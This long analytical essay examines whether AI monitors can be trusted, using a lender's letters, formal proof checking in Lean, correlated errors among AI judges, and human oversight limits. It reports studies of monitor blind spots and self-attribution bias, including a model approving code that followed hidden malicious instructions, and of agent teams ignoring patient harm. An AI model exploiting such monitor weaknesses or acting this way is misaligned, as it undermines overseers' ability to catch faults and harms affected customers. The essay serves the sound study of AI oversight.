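A monitor's good record only shows that it works under the conditions it has already faced. Suppose most of the lender's misquoted rates happen to be in letters that use an old template, and the monitor has learned to flag the template. It does well on every test until the lender retires the template, and then it stops catching errors. Someone who could follow its reasoning would have predicted this. The FSB's draft says that, other things equal, less explainable systems leave more uncertainty. It accepts limited explainability in some fraud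 detection, where accuracy may justify it, but says credit decisions may warrant more. A borrower who asks why the lender refused her also needs a reason, which the model's error rate doesn't provide.

So the premise that trust requires understanding is false where the lender keeps learning the correct answers and comparing them with the monitor's verdicts. It is much more plausible for refusals.

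### Monitors simpler than what they watch

Many useful monitors are not opaque. The lender's rule against offering a rate below a fixed floor only requires comparing two numbers, as does a spending limit that stops any agent from paying out more than $500. If an agent tries to pay $8,000, the limit blocks the payment, and nobody has to understand why the agent wanted to make it.

This also answers the complaint that a monitor takes nothing away. The agent is still as hard to follow, but the lender has less need to follow it, because one kind of harm can't happen while the limit works. The limit does have to cover the right thing. An agent that may pay $500 at a time can still pay out $50,000 in 100 payments, so the lender also needs a limit on the daily total.

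Amberg's warning applies even to rules this simple, because the software that enforces them can have bugs. For some rules, engineers can rule out many of those bugs mathematically. Amazon's cloud business has a language called Cedar for writing rules about who may do what in a computer system. According to the website of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, Amazon's engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, proved that it has certain security properties, and then compared it with the software in use. Such proofs don't stop a manager from raising the limit from $500 to $50,000. But an auditor who reads the settings will see the new number at once, while a change in a language model's parameters is not visible in this way.

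A language model a hundredth the size of the agent it monitors is cheaper and faster to run, but a compliance officer still can't follow how it produces a verdict. By contrast, she can work through a scoring formula with eight inputs by hand.

Simple monitors also miss many faults. The floor on rates catches offers that are too low but not ones that are too high, and neither the floor nor the spending limit can detect a rude letter. If simple monitors could catch only simple faults, the objection would still hold for difficult ones. The best evidence that they can catch difficult faults too comes from mathematics.

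### A proof too long for anyone to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge produced the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines of Lean code. A person who spent five seconds on each line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost 12 years just to look at it all, and understanding it would take far longer.

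The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct. This was possible because the proof is formal. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A formal proof includes every step, even those an ordinary proof leaves for a trained reader to fill in, so a program can check whether the rules allow each one. For example, if one line proves something for all even numbers and the next applies it to 10, the program checks that 10 is even and that the rules allow the step.

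*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean checks proofs with a small component called the kernel. Every proof has to pass the kernel, so mathematicians need to trust only that program, which people can study, and not the rest of Lean or whoever wrote the proof. The opacity of Claude, which found the proof, therefore makes no difference, because a working kernel would have rejected the first invalid step even if Claude had been careless or had tried to cheat.

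Because the kernel might have a bug, other people write their own checkers and run the proof through those too. Andrew Sutherland of MIT used Anthropic's coding agent to run several on the Riemann proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. An AI therefore helped to check an AI's proof, which would be worrying if its report were the only evidence, but dozens of people compiled the code themselves and got the same output. The checkers worked on an export of the proof that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the source could interfere with them.

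### When the checker was wrong

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it exploited a kernel bug, a missing check, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour of receiving the report. The false proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed.

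Two experts drew opposite lessons. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed, and he compares the practice to towing a spare car that also fails to start. De Moura, who created Lean, replies that fooling both programs took two distinct bugs, and that users need current versions of both. Paulson's observation is some evidence against independent checkers, but such bugs were rare before 2026, so the checkers had few chances to catch one.

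Lean's developers then built checkers that come with their own proofs. Claude wrote one called con-leche, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, together with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, lists the proof's remaining assumptions, which are that standard set theory is free of contradictions and that the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program works properly. To reduce the second risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then proved that the translation follows the same checking procedure. The process is still circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof. A bug in the kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but only if this particular proof happened to trigger it.

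An opaque AI system can build a monitor that isn't opaque. Claude wrote the new checker, con-leche, as an ordinary program with a proof that other programs can check, and this made the whole arrangement more trustworthy. A lender could likewise ask a language model to write its rules as short programs that staff can read and test, instead of asking the model to judge each letter.

### What a person still has to read

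The checkers established that the proof proves the statement at its head, but they could not establish that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a person needs to read only about 20 lines to know what the release proved.

Even a short statement is easy to get wrong. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Zeta has no value at 1, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere, so the Lean definition assigns one there, about −0.977. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had written a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* well before anyone had a proof. Artificial Wasteland recounts that Loeffler's first version made no exception for 1, until two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that version would have been trivially false,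 and Lean would still have accepted it as a valid statement.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, gives more examples. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw that the code had passed the checker could easily have assumed so. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, currently depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions, so the statement itself is becoming hard to check.

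"Treats customers fairly" has no formal statement. The lender could write substitutes for it, such as a rule that every letter to a borrower in arrears mentions payment breaks. A program could check all 2,000 letters a day against that rule with almost no errors, but it would pass a letter that mentions payment breaks on its fourth page, sent to a man who has told the lender that he struggles to read. A proof that Langenbucher's credit model ignores sex would have the same weakness, because the model could still use first names.

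A proof checker can make an opaque system's work trustworthy only where someone has written down exactly what counts as correct. Such definitions exist for interest rates, spending limits and deadlines, but not for much of what a compliance department judges.

### Explanations that need explaining

Another possible remedy is to explain the opaque monitor's output with tools that engineers use to analyse a model after the fact. Many change one input at a time and record how the output changes. If the credit model's score falls sharply when an applicant's income falls and hardly moves when her age changes, income probably affects the score more than age does. The FSB's draft distinguishes global explanations, which cover a model's behaviour across all borrowers, from local ones, which cover a single decision. For an agent, a local explanation would trace the steps and tools that led to one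 result, which is the tracing that Hays fears losing.

The draft also warns that some of these methods "may themselves rely on additional models". Shark lists explanation tools among the ways AI can audit AI, and describes these tools as specialised models. In one common technique, engineers train a simple model to imitate the complicated one and read the simple model instead. The explanation is only as good as the imitation, so somebody has to check the imitation too.

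Measuring how often an imitation agrees with the monitor across all cases can mislead. The lender's monitor passes 197,822 of its 200,000 daily cases, so an imitation that passed everything would agree with it 98.9% of the time and explain nothing about why it flags a letter. The lender would have to compare the two on the flagged cases, where such an imitation would never agree with the monitor. The FSB's draft also notes that explanations can depend on assumptions or go wrong when two inputs move together, as income and postcode often do. It suggests combining several methods and not treating any of them as sufficient.

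A language model can also write out its reasons, but nothing guarantees that these reasons produced its verdict. They can still be useful if they point to evidence. Suppose the monitor flags a letter and adds that the borrower reported losing her job on 3 March. A reviewer who confirms this in the file has a good reason to stop the letter, regardless of how the monitor reached its verdict. An explanation the reviewer can't check, such as "the tone seems insensitive", is much less useful.

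Where a system cannot be explained well enough, the draft recommends other protections, such as stricter limits on use, comparison with a rival model, more testing and closer human scrutiny. If those are not enough, it suggests the firm consider a more explainable system, or one without AI, even if it performs worse.

### Two monitors at the lender

Suppose the lender has two more monitors. One, an income rule, flags any loan whose monthly repayment exceeds 35% of the applicant's verified income. The other, a language model, reads conversations with vulnerable customers, such as people who are ill, bereaved or in serious debt, and judges whether the agent treated them fairly.

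A compliance officer can check any result of the income rule by hand. A repayment of $420 on an income of $1,150 is 36.5%, which is above the 35% threshold, so the rule flags the loan. The rule can still be wrong, because the income figure may be false or 35% may be a bad threshold for someone with three children, but she can see these problems and argue about them. The objection from opacity therefore fails for this rule, because everyone can follow the layer it adds. The rule also stops the credit model from approving an oversized loan unnoticed, however the model reached its decision.

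The language model is harder to check. A customer writes that her husband always handled their money and that he died last month. The agent offers condolences, explains the arrears correctly and asks her to choose one of three repayment plans by Friday. The monitor passes the conversation. Nobody can follow how it reached that verdict, and there is no recorded right answer to compare it with. If she was unfairly rushed, the lender may not find out until a complaint arrives months later, or may never find out.

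The lender could ask experienced officers to judge the same conversations, but they won't always agree. Suppose two officers read 100 conversations and reach different verdicts on 20. If the monitor's verdicts always match one officer's, its error rate is zero by her standard and 20% by her colleague's. As with the letters about payment breaks, the lender has to choose a standard before it can measure errors.

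The objection largely holds for this monitor, but it matters more when the model passes a conversation than when it flags one. An officer reads each flagged conversation and forms her own view, so the model's opacity wastes a few minutes of her time at worst. Nobody reads the conversations that the model passes, so the lender has little evidence beyond the model's verdict that those customers were all right. The lender can therefore use the flags to find customers who need help, but if the model passes 99% of vulnerable customers' conversations, it should not tell its board on that basis that 99% of them receive fair treatment.

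The lender can also give the model less to judge. A simple program can check whether the agent recorded that the customer was recently bereaved, whether it offered her a call with a person, and whether it gave her at least 14 days to choose a plan. The last check would have caught the Friday deadline. The model would still have to judge whether the agent's tone was kind and whether a grieving customer could have understood the three plans.

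## When two monitors make the same mistakes

The lender could also buy a second language model to check the conversations and letters that the first one passes. Whether that is worth the money depends on how often the second model misses the same faults as the first, and on who controls the two models.

Independence therefore has two meanings. Two monitors are statistically independent if learning that one has missed a fault doesn't change the odds that the other has missed it too. A monitor is organisationally independent if the people who build, configure and pay for the supervised system do none of those things for the monitor. A lender can have either kind without the other. Two monitors from rival companies may miss the same faults because both learned from the same web pages. A simple program that compares quoted rates with borrowers' files may rarely fail on the letters that a language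 model gets wrong, even if the credit department runs both.

### What a second monitor adds

Suppose each monitor has a miss rate of *m*, and the correlation between their misses is *r*. If *r* is 0, they miss the same faults only as often as chance predicts, and if it is 1, they always miss the same ones. The probability that both miss a given fault is

*m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. The lender's monitor has a miss rate of 0.1, and there are 200 faults a day. The table shows the effect of adding a second, equally good monitor and letting either one raise an alert, assuming false alarms are as correlated as misses.

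| Correlation *r* | Faults that both miss each day | False alarms each day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3,976 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 2,987 |
| 1 | 20 | 1,998 |

If the errors are independent, false alarms nearly double, as they did when the lender ran a single monitor twice. The lender could avoid the extra alerts by acting only when both monitors flag a case. Independent monitors would then raise 20 false alarms a day, but 38 faults would escape instead of 20, because a fault would escape if either monitor missed it.

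Suppose that 5% of faults are invisible to every monitor, perhaps because the error is in the borrower's file and the letter copies it faithfully. At least 10 faults will escape every day, however many monitors the lender adds. If each monitor misses those 10 and another 10 at random, two monitors together let through about 10.5 faults a day and three let through about 10.03. The third monitor catches about one more fault every two days and adds 1,958 false alarms a day, which take 12 reviewers to check.

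### Programs that failed together

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the first proposal to 1978. The method works best if programs written independently also fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

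Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, without discussing it. After each program passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

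About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and students made similar mistakes there without copying one another.

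Knight and Leveson studied one small application and concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Agents built on models from several companies wrote 48 programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures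 from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that using different models reduced shared mistakes much more than using different prompts or programming languages. The study had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. A vote among five solutions raised the average success rate from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the solutions came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

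Shared errors can also lead the lender to underestimate how many faults both monitors miss. Knight and Leveson report that some engineers wanted to test critical software by running two versions and assuming that the output was right whenever the two agreed. The lender might make a similar mistake. If the correlation is 0.5, each monitor catches 180 faults a day and 171 of them are the same, so together they catch 189 and miss 11. The lender sees only that the second monitor caught 95% of the faults the first one caught. If it assumes that the second monitor also catches 95% of all faults, it will estimate that there are about 189.5 in total and that less than one a day escapes both monitors.

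### How similar the models' errors are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is the closest published test of several AI monitors. Nine language models from seven companies judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

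A formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) votes, so nine judges at 0.39 are worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise this above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges on the panel agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

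All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. A typical judge made about 325 errors, so these shared errors were about a sixth of its total. The lender example assumes that invisible faults are half of what each monitor misses, which is harsher than these results. People also disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of the "errors" are debatable, but even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes.

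At a correlation of 0.39, the lender's two monitors would let through nine faults a day, so the second monitor would still cut the number of missed faults by more than half.

Buying from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. (This figure doesn't fit into the formula for two monitors, because a monitor that only passes or flags has just one way to be wrong.)

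*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. It measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance, and the overlap grew as models became more capable, even between models from different companies. The adjustment for chance matters because two accurate monitors will agree on most faults even if their mistakes are independent. If each catches 90% of faults, they will reach the same verdict on 82% of them. Agreement of 91% is only a little higher, but it corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes and means that 11 of every 200 faults escape both monitors instead of two.

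So a lender that buys the two best monitors on the market may get two that are unusually alike. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar forecasting errors in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests three causes: overlapping training data, similar methods of fine-tuning on people's ratings, and a common basic design. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in one comparison failed the same 160 of some 12,000 questions, although a few of those questions may have had wrong answer keys.

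Most of these studies used multiple-choice questions and models older than those of late 2026, so the lender can't assume that the correlation between its own monitors is 0.39. It has to measure the correlation on faults it knows about from a source other than the monitors. If it plants 500 faults and each monitor misses 50, both would miss about five of the same faults if their errors were independent. If both miss 25 of the same faults, the correlation is about 0.44, at least for the kinds of faults it planted.

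Shared errors also weaken the outside checks that a lender relies on. A rival lender won't accept wrongly refused applicants if a similar model refuses them too. Kim and colleagues simulated this for hiring, with 20 employers each picking a language model at random and interviewing the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any of them, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the comparison overstates the harm.

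### Models that judge their own work

An AI judge without an answer key tends to mark an answer correct if it would have given the same answer itself, so it will be too generous to any model that shares its misconceptions. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, and the pattern held after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model above a larger, more accurate model from Meta.

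A model can also judge an action more leniently because it has just taken that action. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by asking them to rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. The models rated the same actions either in the conversation where they had produced them or in a new one. They were more lenient in the original conversation, especially towards bad work. In one test, a model was five times as likely in the original conversation to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in its source material. In another, the chance that a monitor rated a working piece of code above a broken one fell from 99% to 89%.

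Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias seems to come from the layout of the conversation. If the lender wants a model to check its own letters, it should open a new conversation for the check, which is easy to do. It should also test the monitor on letters from the agent it will actually monitor, since Khullar and colleagues found that self-checking looked better on stock examples than on a model's own fresh work. A new conversation won't correct misconceptions, though. If the model has wrongly learned that a borrower in arrears has no right to a payment break, it will make that mistake in every conversation.

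### Monitors that leave the work to each other

The formula assumes that each monitor checks as carefully alongside other monitors as it does alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. It compared a single AI agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model, one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

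With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the program built by a team of agents than for the one built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, so a firm can't predict from one task how a team will behave in another.

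The researchers attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume someone else will act. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program. When they noticed that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem or treat it as another agent's job. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points better than teams. Once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to four points and was no longer statistically significant. The recommender task gave weaker evidence for this explanation. Another Claude model also classified the agents' behaviour, a small example of related models judging each other.

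Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. The researchers had agents review each other's work, appointed separate reviewers, told reviewers to look for safety problems and gave the team a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work, and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent.

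Those agents were mostly building software rather than monitoring it, and all of them were Claude models. If monitors do the same, it could cancel the benefit of a second one. Suppose each of the lender's monitors relies on the other and its miss rate rises from 10% to 32%. Even if their errors are independent, about 10% of faults will get past both, no better than with one monitor working alone. The lender can reduce this risk by not telling either monitor that the other exists, and by making one person or system responsible for faults that fall between them.

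### One supplier, one model, one team

The same supplier often sells both the agent and its monitor. The two then work together from the first day, and the supplier knows how its agent tends to fail. But a single decision by the supplier can weaken both. If it moves all its products to a new model at once, the agent may start making a new kind of mistake just as the monitor becomes unable to detect it. The supplier also has a commercial reason not to sell a monitor that makes its agent look bad.

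Two otherwise unrelated systems can share a fault through their instructions. Suppose one team in customer service writes the instructions for both the agent and the monitor, and reads the rule on payment breaks too narrowly. The agent leaves the payment break out of its letters, and the monitor passes them. The correlation for this fault would be 1 even if the lender bought the two models from different companies. The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggests that staff who did not design or develop an AI system should monitor it once it is in use. By the same principle, compliance staff would write the monitor's instructions from the rule itself, not from customer service's summary.

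*The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) goes much further. Sawaf calls AI governance "incoherent on its face" when it depends on the entity it governs, and compares it to a football team that referees its own match. An evaluator that is part of the system it evaluates will drift when the system drifts. Even if it caught every fault, outsiders would have only the operator's word for it. Courts, auditors and drug regulators judge from outside, and Sawaf wants AI to be judged the same way, by a separate layer that the operator does not control. This layer would see everything that passes between the system and its users and apply public rules.

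The claim about drift is too strong as a general rule. The models that Khullar and colleagues tested separated good code from bad almost perfectly when they saw their own work in a new conversation, so a model can catch many of its own mistakes. The claim about verification is more convincing, because a lender that builds, runs and tests its monitor gives its regulator little reason to believe the reported miss rate. Taken literally, though, Sawaf's standard would also rule out compliance and internal audit departments, which work for the firms they check. Sawaf concedes that self-regulation can function with external oversight, and a lender with a well-informed regulator might meet that condition. An outside layer could also make the same mistakes as the systems it judges. If it used a similar language model, it would miss many of the same problems, and if every lender had to use it, they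 would all miss those problems at once.

Supporters of the opposing view think that no single monitor has to be outside the firm, or even very good, as long as there are many and they differ. An immune system protects the body although no cell recognises every infection, and a misbehaving agent would have to fool every monitor at once. If their errors were independent, six monitors that each miss half of all faults would together miss only one in 64, or about three a day at the lender, compared with 20 for its one good monitor. But the errors of Kohli's nine judges overlapped so much that they were worth about two independent judges. The results from Ron and colleagues support a more modest claim, that a few different systems do much better than one even though their errors overlap.

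### What diversity costs

Language models have made it cheap to produce another version of a program, as Shape of Code points out, and a second monitor may be cheap to run too. Most of the lender's cost is paying reviewers to read the extra alerts. At a correlation of 0.39, a second monitor would catch 11 more faults a day and raise about 1,200 more false alarms, so the lender would need eight more reviewers. Each of them would find between one and two faults a day, while each of the 14 who handle the first monitor's alerts finds about 13. The new reviewers would still find more than a reviewer who reads cases at random, who finds one fault every six days.

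The lender may get better value from a worse monitor that fails in different ways. If the second monitor misses 40% of faults but its errors are independent of the first's, both will miss eight faults a day. If it misses only 10% but its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, both will miss 11. The worse monitor is the better choice only if either monitor can raise an alert on its own and the worse one doesn't produce many more false alarms. In a majority vote, weak judges can outvote a good one, which is one reason Kohli's best judge did better than the full panel on some tests.

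Giving a monitor different data often helps more than using a different model. Two models that read the same file will both accept a false income figure in it, but a monitor that tracks missed repayments may reveal the problem. The Financial Stability Board's draft likewise says that comparing two systems is most useful when they use different data or methods. A monitor with separate data takes more work to set up, because someone has to connect it to another source, and its warning may come only after months. An ordinary program that compares quoted rates with the file is faster and raises few false alarms, but staff have to write and maintain a separate rule for each kind of fault.

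Separate instructions take staff time and create disagreements. If two teams independently turn the rule on payment breaks into instructions, their monitors will sometimes give different verdicts on the same letter. Some of those disagreements will show that the rule is ambiguous, which the lender would otherwise have learned from a complaint. Once the head of compliance settles on one reading, both monitors will share any mistake in it.

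People probably differ more from an AI monitor than any other monitor the lender could use. Kohli estimates that ten people's answers were worth between four and six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models' answers. People also notice things that nobody asked them to look for. Even a few people may catch faults that every model misses, if they judge cases before seeing any monitor's verdict.

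## What people detect when they supervise a monitoring system

Suppose the lender puts a compliance officer above its monitors, with the power to stop any letter. On the organisation chart, the regress ends with a person. Firms rely heavily on people in this position. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. Whether the regress ends with the officer in practice depends on what she would notice, which varies with what she is looking at.

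### Outputs, alerts and the monitor itself

The supervisor can read the agents' letters and decisions, or only the monitor's alerts. She can also examine the monitor itself to find out how often it misses faults, which kinds it misses and whether it applies the right standard. These are different jobs, partly because faults are much more common in some of the material she might review than in the rest.

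| What she reviews | Amount each day | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| All letters and decisions | 200,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cases the monitor flagged | 2,178 | 1 in 12 |
| Cases the monitor passed | 197,822 | 1 in 9,900 |
| The monitor | One system | Does not apply |

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes overseers who help make a decision from those who audit or correct it afterwards. The two groups may need different training. A doctor who works with a medical AI has to know medicine, while an auditor of the same AI may need statistics more. Similarly, someone who reads letters well may not be good at examining monitors.

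Most experiments have tested how well people check outputs, or a machine's advice about those outputs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that the checking tasks were mostly artificial, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work. An experiment in which radiologists miss tumours is some evidence about an officer who reads letters, but it may have no bearing on one who designs a test for the monitor.

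### Four conditions and a dashboard

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an effective overseer needs causal power (some action of hers would avert the harm), epistemic access (she knows about the risk and the action), self-control (she is able to carry the action through) and fitting intentions (she wants to do so). How much of each she needs depends on the job.

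Suppose the officer's dashboard shows the number of alerts that day and a list of flagged letters, with buttons to stop or release each letter.

The supervisor has little information about how well the monitor works because the dashboard shows nothing about the cases it passed. If the monitor's miss rate doubled from 10% to 20%, daily alerts would fall from 2,178 to 2,158, but chance alone would typically move the daily total by about 46. Averages over several months might reveal the change, but only if nothing else about the business changed in that time.

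She has causal power only over the flagged letters. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A box marked "report a problem with the monitor" is a pseudo-option if nobody reads the reports. A button that halts all lending is a real option, though she would need to be very sure before pressing it.

Self-control includes being able to keep paying attention. If the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the overseer doesn't meet this condition, and the design of the job is at fault. A daily quota of alerts affects her intentions by giving her a reason to click quickly. Making her account for her decisions can help or harm. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who has to file a report whenever she overrules the system may stop overruling it.

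*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on these conditions but pays more attention to the organisation around the overseer. It divides the knowledge condition into whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether she interprets it correctly. The division is useful because training can help overseers notice and interpret information better but cannot supply information that the dashboard leaves out.

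They also spread oversight over several layers. Some people correct individual outputs as they appear, others watch the system's overall behaviour for weeks and can have it retrained or redesigned, and compliance staff enforce the rules. The lender's officer works in the first layer. The lender has assigned nobody to watch the monitor's overall behaviour, and adding more officers with the same dashboard would not fill that gap. Neither paper measures whether people catch more faults when a firm meets the paper's conditions, so that evidence has to come from experiments.

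### Accepting the machine's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People overlook problems the machine did not flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the existing experiments and concluded that complacency arises when an automated task competes with a person's other tasks for attention. Complacency is more likely when the machine is reliable, because attending to other tasks is then a sensible use of time.

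Giving the officer no other tasks would not be enough to prevent automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, notes that the bias also occurs when people have a single task, and that one cause may be the difficulty of verifying the output.

In a mammography study, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 40 cases with an AI's suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings by inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. The most experienced readers were less affected, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

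In an experiment from the same paper, people wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. A human colleague's mistaken verdict can therefore mislead a reviewer too, and the lender would gain more from having its officers judge a case before they see any verdict than from changing who delivers the verdict.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. If the officer can release a letter with one click but has to fill in a form to stop it, the lender should expect her to release too many letters.

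Unlike studies that find people trust machines too much, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people rejected correct advice from a machine more often than they accepted wrong advice. This was true both of people at the US military academy at West Point and of members of the public. One group followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%. The result suggests that reviewers may dismiss correct alerts. The experiment did not test the error that matters most in monitoring, which is overlooking something because the machine raised no alarm.

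### Looking for something rare

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Wolfe and colleagues described this low-prevalence effect in 2005 in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report that making targets rarer alone raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40% in a wide range of tasks.

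A person's miss rate depends on both how well she can tell faulty letters from good ones and how much evidence she wants before she calls a letter faulty. Suppose each letter gives the officer some impression that it is wrong. The strength of this impression follows a bell curve centred on 0 for good letters and an identical curve centred on 2.56 for faulty ones, measured in standard deviations. If she flags everything above 1.28, halfway between, she misses 10% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of good letters. Raising her threshold to 2.05 does not change her ability to tell the letters apart, but she then wrongly flags only 2% of good letters and misses about 30% of faults.

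Caruso and colleagues combined 62 results from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals did no better than novices. The shifts were smaller in larger studies, possibly because small studies with weak results went unpublished, so the true average may be lower.

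Radiologists in one study also missed more cancers when cancer was rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes how researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a breast screening service's normal workload over nine months. The service's radiologists knew about the experiment but not which scans belonged to it. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans in one session. WBUR (2011) reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session, where half the cases had cancer.

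People are also more likely to miss a kind of target that rarely appears. In a baggage-screening game, players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The lender's faults come in many kinds, so each kind is even rarer than faults in general.

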